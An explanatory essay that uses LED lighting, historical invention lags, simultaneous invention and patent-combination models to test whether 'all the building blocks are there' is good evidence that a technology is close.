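# Is "all the building blocks are there" good evidence that a technology is close?

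## What does someone claim who says that all the building blocks are there?

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that "all the pieces are in place" for automating the engineering side of AI development. Based on this and other public evidence, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved.

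The parts claim is the argument that a system must be close because all its components already exist. Forecasts of many technologies use similar reasoning. A component (or part, or building block) is a device, material, method or piece of knowledge that a larger technology needs and people can develop separately. The system is the complete technology, with its components working together on the intended task.

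### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the parts claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system needs components A, B, C and so on up to N.
2. Each of these components exists.
3. Joining them, which engineers call integration, is ordinary engineering.
4. Therefore the system is close.

Any one of the three premises can be false while the other two are true. The light-emitting diode (LED) bulb is a convenient test case because the dates when its components arrived are well documented. An LED is a small piece of semiconductor with two layers, one with surplus electrons and one with "holes", where electrons are missing. A voltage drives electrons and holes together at the junction between the layers, and they give off light as they combine. The colour depends mostly on the material. White light needs a mixture of colours, most obviously red, green and blue.

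Someone planning a white LED lamp in 1970 might have listed three components: a red, a green and a blue diode. That list would have been wrong, because when the Japanese company Nichia made a white LED in 1996, it used only a blue diode, covered with a phosphor. The phosphor absorbs part of the blue light and gives off yellow, and the two colours together look white. A household bulb also needs a driver (the circuit that feeds the diodes a suitable current), a heat sink, optics and seals. The US Department of Energy (2014) warned that a failure in any of these parts, not only in the diodes, can make the whole product fail.

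A component can also exist but not be good enough for the job. In 1992 Shuji Nakamura of Nichia made a blue LED 100 times as bright as the "pseudo-blue" ones then on the market, according to UC Santa Barbara. So even without Nakamura's LED, a buyer that year could have found red, green and blue LEDs for sale, but could not have lit a room with them.

The components also have to work together. An LED replacement bulb has to fit its diodes, driver and heat sink into the shape of the old glass bulb, and the diodes wear out early if they run hot. The National Academies' *Assessment of Solid-State Lighting Products* found that in early 2012 heat still made it difficult to build a long-lived, reliable replacement for incandescent bulbs above 75 watts, even though each component worked well enough by itself. It is arguable whether this counts against the premise, because by 2016 shops widely stocked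 replacements for 75-watt and 100-watt bulbs, and the bulbs had improved through changes such as smaller electronics and better heat transfer, which most people would call ordinary engineering. But "ordinary" here can only mean that no discovery is missing, and such work may still take years.

### Four meanings of "exists"

Much of the trouble with the second premise comes from its verb, because a component may exist only in the sense that people know it in principle. At the end of the 1950s, researchers at Philips seriously considered a new kind of lighting based on gallium nitride, the material later used to make blue LEDs. They could grow it only as a powder of tiny crystals, in which they could not form a junction, so they turned to another material (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Efficient blue light-emitting diodes leading to bright and energy-saving white light sources*, 2014).

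Herbert Maruska, then at Stanford, had shown the component in a laboratory by 1972. Physics Today reports that he added magnesium to gallium nitride and got blue-violet light. But the magnesium-doped layer was an insulator, so the holes in it could not move, and a diode needs mobile holes to work well.

It took two more decades for the components to become available at the needed performance. In a 1973 review, the physicist Jacques Pankove correctly identified the remaining problems as growing clean, strain-free crystals and making a layer with plenty of holes. Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano solved the crystal problem in 1986 by growing the gallium nitride on a film of aluminium nitride 30 nanometres thick. At the end of the decade they noticed by chance that a sample gave more light under an electron microscope, and then found that an electron beam improved the magnesium-doped layer. Nakamura's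 group later explained that hydrogen had been binding to the magnesium and disabling it, and that either the beam or simple heating broke the bond. Researchers had known what was missing for about fifteen years before they could supply it.

The performance a component needs also depends on the system it is used in. Nichia's white LED of 1996 gave 5 lumens of light per watt, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *First delivery of 100 lm/W white LED samples (Nichia)* (2019). That was enough to backlight a liquid crystal display, but far too little to compete in room lighting with an incandescent bulb, which gives up to 20 lumens per watt. Nichia did not deliver its first samples of a white LED that gave 100 lumens per watt until 2006.

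Finally, the person may be claiming that the building blocks are available at an acceptable price. LEDs Magazine reported that when Philips prepared to sell its best household LED bulb in 2012, it set a retail price of $50, though subsidies from electricity companies would lower this in many cases. That price is for the whole bulb, so it gives only a rough idea of what the diodes cost, but few households would pay $50 to replace a cheap bulb that works.

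A speaker who says that blue LEDs exist in 1960, 1975, 1995 and 2012 is right in a different sense each time. Only the later senses give much support to the claim that a technology is close.

### Four meanings of "close"

The conclusion that the technology is close is just as vague. Suppose someone announced in 1992, now that good diodes of all three colours existed, that LED lighting was close. If they meant that a first working example would come soon, the forecast was excellent, because the white LED followed four years later.

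If it meant a reliable product, the wait was nearly two decades. In 2008 most LED replacement bulbs were of poor quality, according to the US Department of Energy's *L Prize Competition Drives Technology Innovation, Energy Savings*, and the department set up a prize for a good substitute for the 60-watt bulb. Philips submitted 2,000 samples in late 2009 and won in August 2011, after 18 months of testing, some of it under extreme conditions. Commercial success is harder to date, but by 2016 many competing 60-watt replacements were on sale and prices had fallen.

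Wide use came later still. Only 4% of American households lit their homes mostly with LEDs in 2015, compared with 63% in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026). LEDs therefore became the main lighting in most homes between 23 and 32 years after the third colour arrived. The same forecast, made when the third colour arrived, would have been off by a factor of about six depending on what the speaker meant.

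Economists have long separated these stages. Joseph Schumpeter divided technological change into invention (creating a new technology), innovation (introducing it commercially) and diffusion (its spread). In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that software takes twenty years or more to spread at scale and hardware takes longer, and that a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of large-scale use. These are a practitioner's rules of thumb, supported by examples he chose. LED bulbs spread faster than his estimate for hardware, going from the prize-winning product to most American homes in about twelve years.

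One likely reason is that an LED bulb screws into the old socket. Electric motors, by contrast, took about fifty years to transform factory production, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories around many small motors in place of one central power shaft, according to an essay from Roots of Progress (2024). Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but engines didn't drive ships and locomotives until about a century later, partly because they were too heavy and burned too much coal. A list of the electric motor's components, however, would have given no hint that factories had to be rebuilt. Having all the components is evidence mainly about when the first working example will arrive, and it is weaker evidence about each later stage.

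### Why the argument has force

Although the parts claim has gaps, it rests on a respectable theory of where technologies come from, which the economist W. Brian Arthur set out in *The structure of invention* (2007). Arthur defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose. Each technology uses some natural effect and consists of components that are themselves technologies, with components of their own, sometimes five or six layers down. GPS, an example from Arthur's *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, combines satellites, computing chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks, all of which existed before it. New combinations then become components for later technologies.

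Combining existing technologies cannot explain every new one, since flint cannot be combined into a magnetic resonance scanner. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) Arthur adds a second source of novelty: people occasionally use existing technologies to harness a newly discovered effect, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives them new building blocks. With that addition, the theory has some quantitative support. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) tested a model of recursive combination on historical data from three domains and found that new technologies arise as combinations of existing ones.

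If Arthur is right, "all the parts exist" is true of every invention shortly before it appears, but it may also have been true for a long time before that. His example of the laser printer shows how much work can remain. Computers, lasers and xerographic copying all existed when Gary Starkweather began work on it at Xerox in the early 1970s, and others had already considered using a laser to paint an image onto a copier drum. Starkweather still had to find a way to switch the beam on and off 50 million times a second. The laser was too heavy to sweep back and forth, so he moved the beam with a spinning mirror of many facets. Machining the facets to the required alignment would have cost too much, so he designed a lens to correct for the error. Arthur concludes that solving such subproblems is often most of the work, and that access to building blocks is "not sufficient" for radically new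 technology. It also takes people with long practice in handling the effects involved. Such know-how is a component too, though parts lists tend to leave it out.

Someone who says that all the building blocks are there is claiming that the technology lies within what the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the adjacent possible. *Kauffman's Law* (2004) describes this as the set of new molecules that can form from those that exist now, and Kauffman suggests that technology advances in a similar way. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) applies the idea to tools and goods, where it covers whatever could arise next from what already exists. The claim is informative because most imaginable technologies lie outside the adjacent possible. But being inside it doesn't determine when a technology will be built, and it also includes many things that nobody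 will ever make.

A missing building block is much stronger evidence that a technology is not close than a complete set is that it is close. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) gave Akasaki, Amano and Nakamura the Nobel Prize, it noted that red and green diodes had been around for a long time, but that white lamps were impossible without blue light. For three decades, anyone who knew only that the blue LED was missing could have correctly dismissed every prediction that LEDs would light rooms within a year or two.

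In a computer experiment, Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak gave a program one primitive component, a simple logic circuit called a NAND gate, and a list of useful functions. The program wired components together at random, and any circuit that performed a function on the list became a component for further combinations. Most combinations were useless, but after about a quarter of a million steps the program had produced circuits as complicated as an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak deleted the simpler functions from the list, the program never produced the intermediate circuits or the complex ones.

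Engineers do not combine things at random, so the failure rate is a poor guide to real invention. But NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit, so strictly speaking every part of the adder was there at step one. The program lacked the intermediate assemblies. This suggests that a parts list is better evidence that a technology is close when its entries are large working subsystems than when they are raw ingredients.

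A little probability makes the asymmetry between missing and present parts exact. Suppose for the moment that a system cannot be close unless all its parts exist. Then

P(close, given that all parts exist) = P(close) ÷ P(all parts exist).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is close and a 40% chance that all its parts exist. Learning that a part is missing would lower the 10% to zero, while learning that they all exist would raise it to 25%, so the system would still probably not be close. If the forecaster was already 90% sure that all the parts existed, confirming it would raise the estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

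A technology can be close even when a part is missing. The part may turn up quickly. In 1991 there was no adequate blue LED, and the first white LED came five years later. Engineers may also find a way around the missing part, as they did when a phosphor removed the need for red and green diodes. A missing part is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that a technology isn't close. Having all the parts is weaker evidence that it is close, and how much weaker depends on how long it has usually taken, once all the parts existed, for someone to make them work together.

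## How long did past inventions wait once their parts existed?

An invention's feasibility lag is the time between the earliest date people could have built a working example and the date somebody did. History books usually give the second date. The first is harder to find because it depends on what people could have done but didn't. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to estimate the first date for 190 major inventions with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude.

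### How Potter estimated the lag

Potter had compiled the list a year earlier for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to those with a "profound, global, and enduring" effect on history, and kept the ones that appeared between 1800 and 1970, a period for which he could expect good documentation. His list includes machines, chemicals, electrical devices and medical procedures, along with a few discoveries such as X-rays.

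For each invention, the model estimated when a skilled team could first have built a working example within five years. The instructions limited what the team could invent or discover along the way, because a team free to discover anything could have started in ancient Rome. They still allowed some invention, because without it the team would have got stuck at the first subproblem, as Gary Starkweather would have with the laser printer.

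The answers included an "earliest plausible" date, when such a team might first have succeeded, and an "earliest straightforward" date, when the job would have become straightforward. The straightforward date matches the parts claim more closely, because that claim's third premise is that only ordinary engineering remains.

Because of the five-year limit, the study measures how long inventions waited once they had become fairly quick to build. The time since the last component appeared could be much longer. Suppose that all the components of a machine exist in 1850, but a skilled team would need twenty years to make them work together. By Potter's test, the machine becomes feasible only when progress elsewhere has cut the remaining work to five years. If somebody then builds it promptly, its feasibility lag is close to zero, even though its parts had existed for decades.

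A check of the facts in the model's answers found 97% of them accurate, and Potter examined three cases by hand. He also published the prompt and the output for every invention, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, so anyone can dispute a date. Facts such as when a material went on sale are easier to check than whether a team with that material would have succeeded, which records can't show. Three cases are too few to tell how often the model misjudged this.

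### Most waits were short

The exercise produced dates for 166 of the 190 inventions. Of these, 64% appeared within 50 years of the plausible date and 90% within 50 years of the straightforward date. Waits were shorter after 1900, when 75% of 60 inventions appeared within ten years of the straightforward date. For a sample that small, sampling error alone is roughly ten percentage points either way.

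A minority waited far longer. For 18% of the inventions, the average of the gaps to the plausible and straightforward dates was more than 100 years. At most 10% came more than 50 years after the straightforward date, so at least 8% had an average gap above 100 years even though their straightforward gap was 50 years or less. Their plausible dates must therefore have been more than 150 years before the invention, and more than a century before the straightforward date. Someone who said at the plausible date for one of these inventions that all the building blocks were there would have had a case, but would have died before the invention appeared.

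Potter found that inventions were more often held up by a missing material, device or process than by a gap in scientific understanding. For example, when Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had already filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. Potter thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one, because the materials of the time were not good enough. A parts list of mainly known principles therefore leaves out the kind of component that has most often been missing.

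The lag also differed between fields. Marginal Revolution lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the inventions that came longest after they were feasible, followed by the Jacquard loom and canning. Two of the five are medical and none is electrical. One likely reason is that the parts for electrical inventions were themselves new. Alessandro Volta announced his battery in 1800, and by 1804 Francisco Salvá Campillo had proposed a telegraph that used it. Paper, wood and cloth, by contrast, had been available for many centuries.

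### Ideas behind their time

Alex Tabarrok, the economist who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, calls an idea "behind its time" if people could have had it much earlier but didn't. He distinguishes such ideas from those ahead of their time, like Charles Babbage's analytical engine, and those of their time, which several people often have at once. One of his examples from 2010 of an idea behind its time was the randomised trial. Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010) quotes a passage in which he imagines Aristotle or one of Aristotle's students changing the world by praising randomisation and testing.

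A missing component is easy to overlook in such cases. Aristotle could have assigned patients to treatments by lot, but he had no probability theory for judging whether a difference between two groups was more than luck. Tabarrok himself accepts that some ideas turn out, on closer study, to have needed precursors. The long waits are worth examining both to check for missing components and because the cause of a wait determines whether a similar one is likely today.

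The stethoscope seems to have needed almost no parts. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec rolled a few sheets of paper into a scroll to listen to a patient's heart, and was surprised at how distinctly he heard it, according to *A History of the Improvements Which Practical Medicine Has Derived from Auscultation*. Doctors had long known that the chest makes informative sounds. *The History and Evolution of the Stethoscope* traces the first mention of listening to the breath to an Egyptian papyrus of about 1500 BCE. But few doctors listened to the chest. The profession regarded Hippocrates' passage on the practice as one of his mistakes, and *The Stethoscope* (1910) reports that Laennec admitted he had thought so too.

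By Laennec's time, some physicians were interested in using outward signs to find disease inside the body. Leopold Auenbrugger had introduced tapping on the chest in the 1760s. The profession rejected it, and Laennec's teacher, Jean-Nicolas Corvisart, revived it some thirty years later, according to *Medical Progress*. Laennec then studied chest sounds for three years before he published his treatise, and his successors listened to patients and examined organs after death. A doctor with a paper tube can do little until someone has worked out which sounds go with which diseases. If that knowledge counts as a component, the stethoscope waited much less than three thousand years, and perhaps hardly at all.

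Anaesthesia is a clearer case of delay. Humphry Davy inhaled nitrous oxide for his headaches, and in 1800 he suggested in print that surgeons might use it. Sims wrote in *The Discovery of Anæsthesia* (1877) that the idea was then lost for more than forty years, and he was sure that Davy would have tried it if he had been a surgeon. *Medical Worthies of the West Country* attributes the neglect to the gas's reputation as laughing gas, which kept people from taking it seriously. *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture* also points out that nobody could buy the gas in portable cylinders until 1870, so surgeons would have had to operate where they could make it.

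The lack of cylinders does not explain why surgeons ignored ether, which is a liquid. *History of the Discovery of Modern Anæsthesia* dates ether's discovery to the thirteenth century. It argues that by the 1840s the effects of ether and nitrous oxide were familiar from people who inhaled them for fun, but that nobody dared to use them in surgery until the dentist Horace Wells did so in 1844. In Japan, however, Hanaoka Seishū had operated under general anaesthesia from 1804 with a drug he developed from his knowledge of Chinese herbal medicine, according to *Gastroenterological surgery in Japan*. This was about four decades before Western surgeons had a working anaesthetic, so the length of the wait depends on whose invention one counts.

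The dandy horse, a pedal-less ancestor of the bicycle, was late for a different reason. Karl von Drais built it in 1817 from wood, with iron tyres, and the rider pushed it along with his feet. Crawford (2019) found that inventors had been interested in human-powered vehicles since the early 1400s. They had the materials and the motive, but for centuries they designed four-wheeled carriages, which were presumably too heavy to be practical. Drais's own first attempts had four wheels. Crawford is not sure why nobody thought sooner of imitating a horse and rider instead of a horse and carriage.

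Some inventions came late even though people had the skill and materials to make them. The flying shuttle, which John Kay added to the loom in 1733, required only wood and string, and people had been weaving for about five thousand years by then. Crawford's deeper explanation is economic and cultural: inventors need spare time or backers, customers need spare money, and in most societies it did not occur to people to improve things. He thinks long gaps have become much rarer now that research laboratories and investors pursue an innovation as soon as it looks possible. This fits the shorter waits after 1900.

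It also gives some support to modern claims that a technology is close because its parts exist. People usually make these claims about a technology that many others already want and are trying to build, so it is less likely to be neglected as Davy's suggestion was. The bicycle gives less support, because people tried on and off to build one but kept choosing the wrong design.

### Several inventors at once

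Older evidence on the same question does not rely on an AI model's judgement. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, often at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on the same day. That timing would be a remarkable coincidence if all the telephone's parts had existed for centuries, but much less of one if the last necessary part had arrived recently. A cluster of independent inventors is therefore evidence of a short feasibility lag.

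The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it, which is close to the building-blocks argument. Ogburn thought that, given the boat and the steam engine, the steamboat was highly probable. The steamboat did follow, but Robert Fulton's dates from 1807, almost a century after Newcomen's engine. The example supports the view that an invention eventually follows once its parts exist, but it is little help in predicting how soon.

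The list has other weaknesses as evidence about technology. Most of the entries are results in mathematics and science, such as logarithms and sunspots, which nobody has to manufacture. A cluster can also form long after all the parts exist. Ether anaesthesia is on the list, with five claimants between 1842 and 1846, but it had one of the longest waits in Potter's study. Something other than a new component must have prompted those five people, possibly the fashion for inhaling gases at public lectures.

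A list of examples doesn't show how common simultaneous invention is either. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, looks for studies that start from a whole population of ideas. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate of about 2.5% per project. Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of patented inventions are reinvented over a later decade, and data on legal disputes between rival applicants suggest that simultaneous invention is far rarer.

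Potter's 2025 study found much higher rates. Of his 190 inventions, 105 had more than one independent effort behind them, and for 72 of those, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. He counted generously, including serious attempts that failed and written descriptions that could plausibly have worked. But his rates are probably higher mainly because he looked only at very important inventions, which attract more inventors. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

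Small differences in the yearly rate add up. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else will make a discovery, the chance that nobody does in twenty years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy offers as a possible figure for important ideas but nobody has measured, it falls to 12%. These calculations assume a constant rate.

Clancy also describes something close to a natural experiment. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other, with similar training and access to the same earlier results. Mathematicians need little besides existing knowledge, so the feasibility lag should have been short on both sides. Yet some Soviet results remained undiscovered in America for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He finally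 got help from a Soviet colleague, whose countrymen had done a lot of work on such problems.

Simultaneous invention therefore supports Potter's main result for ideas that many people can see are important, but not a general rule that whatever is possible happens soon. Clancy expects the longest delays for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

### What the figures can support

Potter's dates are for first working examples, which may be of little use. Drais rode his dandy horse nearly 16 kilometres in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage, but IEEE Spectrum calls it too heavy and clumsy, and there were not enough suitable roads. It went out of fashion within about two years. French makers were fitting pedals by the 1860s, John Starley's chain-driven bicycle of 1885 was the first commercially successful model with pedals separate from the wheel,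 and John Dunlop introduced inflatable tyres in 1888. Crawford suspects that a mass-market bicycle, unlike a wooden prototype, needed better metalworking. Every part of the dandy horse was available in 1817, but a practical bicycle was still some seventy years away.

Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan tried to measure this longer interval in 1933. They found a median of 33 years between an invention's origin and its readiness for commerce, with a range from two years to several hundred, according to Godin's *Innovation Without the Word* (2010). This interval is not directly comparable with Potter's lag, since an invention can originate before anyone is able to build it, but it is a better guide to when a technology will go on sale. Brooks considers getting a technology to work at scale "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work at first.

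Hindsight is a further problem. In each case the model had information about how people eventually built the invention, which it could use to identify the binding constraint, the missing or inadequate component that held the technology back. For the aeroplane this was an engine with enough power for its weight, which became available around 1880. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known how the invention would be built. Someone in 1850 could have thought the obstacle was the shape of the wing, and someone in 1885 could have thought there was still no adequate engine. Even in retrospect the binding constraint can be unclear. Crawford couldn't fully separate the bicycle improvements that depended on new materials from those that hadn't occurred to anyone.

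Hindsight may also make the lags look shorter than they were. Historians often explain an invention by what came just before it, and a model that has learned from their books will tend to date feasibility from the same event. If that event wasn't really necessary, the true wait was longer. A lag could also look too long, if the model leaves out a humble but essential component and dates feasibility too early.

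The most serious limitation is that the list contains only things that somebody built. It can show how long successful inventions waited, but a forecaster needs to know what happens to all technologies whose parts exist, including those that never appear. Suppose that 100 technologies have all their parts, that people ever build 40 of them, and that 75% of those 40 arrive within ten years. Then 30 of the 100 arrive within ten years:

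P(built within ten years) = P(ever built) × P(within ten years, given that it is ever built) = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30.

The ten-year chance for any one of them is therefore 30%, not 75%. The 40 is an assumption. If people eventually built 80 of the 100, the chance would be 60%, and if they built 10, it would be 7.5%. To measure the number, someone would have to list technologies once their parts existed, before knowing which succeeded, and then follow them all, which Potter's study was not designed to do.

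The 1970 cut-off adds a smaller bias in the same direction. A device whose parts were complete in 1950 is on the list if it appeared in 1955, but not if it appeared in 1990. The list therefore leaves out some of the longest waits, including most of those for technologies that became feasible late in the period. This could account for part of the improvement after 1900.

How long the parts have existed also matters. In the same example, 30 of the 100 technologies exist after ten years, and people will eventually build only 10 of the other 70. A technology still missing at that point has a one in seven chance of ever appearing, compared with two in five at the start. So unless something else has changed, such as the money available or the number of people trying, a set of parts completed last year is better evidence that a technology is close than a set completed thirty years ago.

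## Can the next combination be predicted from parts already known?

A maser amplifies microwaves as a laser amplifies light. It depends on stimulated emission, in which incoming radiation prompts an atom or molecule to give off more radiation of the same kind. Albert Einstein introduced this idea in 1917, according to Edlén's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics. Electrical engineers were familiar with oscillators, which feed part of an amplifier's output back into its input. But the physicist Charles Townes did not combine the two until April 1951, when he sketched a device that used both. Townes and others already understood most of the physical principles, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings.

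Few people knew both of the fields that the maser combined. Townes (1993), in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, recalled that engineers understood resonators and amplifiers but had never heard of stimulated emission, while physicists who knew about stimulated emission took little interest in amplifiers. Even after his maser was running, Niels Bohr and John von Neumann told him its frequency could not be as narrow as he claimed. They reasoned from the uncertainty principle that molecules passing quickly through the device must produce a spread of frequencies. An engineer would have expected strong feedback to sharpen the frequency. Von Neumann argued the point with Townes at a party, then came back about fifteen minutes later to say that Townes was right.

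Two other groups, at the University of Maryland and in the Soviet Union, had the idea independently at about the same time. All three worked in microwave spectroscopy, the study of molecules through the microwaves they absorb. The field grew up after the Second World War, when physicists came back from radar work with engineering experience and could get surplus equipment free. So although stimulated emission was 34 years old in 1951, people with the right mixture of skills had existed for only a few years. One component, a better way to focus a beam of molecules, was even newer. Townes heard a talk on it a month before he had the idea, and later called it part of what made the maser possible. This makes the maser a weaker example of a combination that waited for decades with every part available, though it is still a good example of one that was hard to see.

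*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of research, assumes that discoveries are rarer when they combine more distant fields. Each extra step of distance cuts the rate of discovery by at least as large a percentage as the one before. If the first step halves the rate, for example, five steps cut it to 1/32 or less. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but the maser is an example consistent with it.

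The laser came much faster, because by then people knew what they were trying to build. In the summer of 1957 Townes began to analyse an "optical maser". Optica lists the main requirements as a material with suitable energy levels, a way to raise enough of its atoms to the higher level, and a cavity in which light could oscillate. Townes thought the necessary optical techniques already existed, but he struggled with the cavity until Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs suggested a Fabry-Perot, a pair of parallel mirrors. Townes knew all about Fabry-Perots but had not thought of using one. Bromberg (1988) reports in *The Birth of the Laser* that five versions of the laser were working by the end of 1960.

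Someone who says all the building blocks are there has already named the system, so the laser after 1957 is a closer comparison than the maser before 1951. Systems that nobody has named are much harder to forecast. In 1937 a panel of leading scientists and engineers advised President Franklin Roosevelt on which technical fields would matter most over the next 25 years. Townes noted that the panel was right about plant breeding but left out antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, computers, the transistor and the laser. The panel could hardly have foreseen nuclear power, because fission was not discovered until the following year. But Alexander Fleming had done his work on antibiotics about eight years before the panel gave its advice, and a group at the California Institute of Technology was already developing rockets.

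### The size of the search

With n parts, each part is either in a combination or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ possible selections. One of these is empty and n of them contain a single part, so the number of combinations of two or more parts is

2ⁿ − n − 1.

Ten parts give 1,013 combinations, twenty give 1,048,555, and forty give about 1.1 trillion. Each new part more than doubles the total. The formula also understates the number of possibilities to search, because it counts each set of parts only once, even when the parts can be arranged in many ways.

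Nearly all of these combinations are useless. As a rough guide, one database of drug therapies covers 901 drugs, which could form 405,450 pairs, but contains only 1,363 known combination therapies of any size. So at most about one pair in 300 is a known therapy, though nobody has tested all the others.

### When combinations become components

Inventors can treat an earlier combination as a single part, so they do not search through raw parts each time. Thomas Fink and Ali Teimouri model the effect of this in *The mathematical structure of innovation*. In their model, an inventor has n of N possible components, chosen at random, and a fixed recipe book determines which combinations are technologies. The inventor can make any technology whose components they have, and the model averages the number of technologies they can make over every possible set of n components.

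Suppose people start treating some combination of k components as one new component, called a module. Every technology that contains the module then needs k − 1 fewer components, so the inventor is more likely to have them all. But there are now N + 1 components to draw from, so the inventor is less likely to have any particular one.

In Fink and Teimouri's smallest example, the components are the letters a, b, c and d, the technologies are ten English words, and the module is "ad". The order and repetition of letters don't matter.

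| Components drawn | Average words from letters alone | Average words once "ad" is a component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 6.60 |

The module helps someone who draws one or two components and hurts someone who draws three or four. In general it helps when

v > [x ÷ (N + 1)] × (p′ + v′), where v = (x − xᵏ)u.

Here x is n/N, the share of all components in hand, and p is the average number of technologies the inventor could make before. The usefulness u is the average number of technologies containing the module that an inventor who already has its k components can make. The primes mean the rate of change as x increases.

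The left side is the gain from drawing the module as one piece, which has a chance of about x, instead of drawing its k components separately, which has a chance of about xᵏ. This gain is larger when more technologies use the module. The right side is the loss from adding an entry to the list, which lowers the share in hand from n/N to n/(N + 1), a fall of x/(N + 1). The term in brackets is the number of technologies lost per unit of that fall.

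Fink and Teimouri applied this test to 38,970 English words, 56,498 recipes and the drug therapies. They looked at combinations of up to five components that occur in at least one technology. Only 3.4% of the letter combinations and about one in 6,600 of the ingredient combinations passed, compared with 44% of the drug combinations. In all three domains, more than 96% of the combinations that passed were complete technologies, such as whole words, rather than fragments. When they treated the best pair as a new component and repeated this twenty times, the number of technologies within reach rose by a factor of 2 to 28.

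This explains why a stock of good modules speeds up invention, but an inventor can't use it to decide which module to build. The calculation takes as given which combinations of the available components work, which is what an inventor has to find out. Words, recipes and drug therapies also need much less engineering than machines do once someone has chosen the ingredients.

The model also gives one reason why long-range forecasts do so badly. Next year's technologies will be built partly from ones that exist now, but those of the year after will be built partly from ones that nobody has seen yet. For example, the laser grew out of the maser, which a forecaster in 1950 could not have included in a list of parts.

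### Two centuries of American patents

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) counted the combinations of technologies in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners describe what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. Of all the patents, 77% had at least two codes, and about 60% had a set of codes that no earlier patent had used. The 60% share stayed almost constant for nearly two hundred years, even though new codes became much rarer after about 1870.

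Most modern patents are therefore for inventions whose parts, at the level of these codes, already existed. That supports Arthur's theory, but the codes could form about 13 billion pairs, far more than the number of patents ever granted. *Scientific Creativity* describes an analysis in which 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions could all be broken down into combinations. Combinations not worth making can be broken down in the same way, including the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example.

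The codes include some hindsight, because the patent office reclassifies older patents when it introduces a new code that fits them. Researchers today therefore see a list of parts that inventors did not have at the time. The codes also cover only what is new in an invention and do not measure its quality.

Still, inventors do not combine codes at random. If they did, they would almost never use the same set twice, but 40% of patents reuse a set. In about 44% of patents with several codes, all the codes come from a single one of 474 broad classes, which would be very unlikely by chance. A forecaster might be able to learn such patterns.

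### Forecasting the next pairing

*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which two technologies will next appear together in a patent, using 1.3 million European patents and 7,200 classification codes. It relies on the idea that before two technologies appear in the same patent, inventors start to describe them in similar language in separate patents.

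To measure this, they built TechToken, a language model that treats each code as a word. It was trained to fill in hidden words and codes from the rest of a patent's title, abstract and codes. The model produces a numerical representation of each code in every patent where the code appears, and the researchers scored each pair of codes by the similarity of their two closest representations, one from each code. They then took pairs that had never appeared together before 2024, scored them using patents from 2019 to 2023, and checked the scores against the patents of 2024. To exclude flukes, they counted a pairing only if it appeared much more often than expected by chance.

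Accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that joined scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. TechToken reached 0.936, compared with 0.856 for a general language model about 25 times larger that was adapted to patents, and 0.725 for a small model trained on patents.

This is a real improvement, but real pairings are so rare that even a good ranking leaves a long list. In one of the study's earlier test periods, only about 1,000 of about 20 million candidate pairs (0.005%) were real pairings. With an AUC of 0.936, each real pairing would rank below about 1.3 million false candidates on average. Even if the top 1% of the list contained every real pairing, 99.5% of that shortlist would be false alarms. A company could use such scores to decide where to look first, but a high score would not mean that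 a pairing was likely to happen.

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, tried to predict how often a new pairing will be reused. They studied 201,710 first-time pairs of codes in US patents from 2002 to 2022 and sorted them into three groups by the shape of their reuse over twenty years: sustained growth, moderate growth that levels off, and an almost immediate plateau. They then tried to predict each pair's group from seven facts available in the first year, such as how many inventions had already used the pair and how closely related the two codes were.

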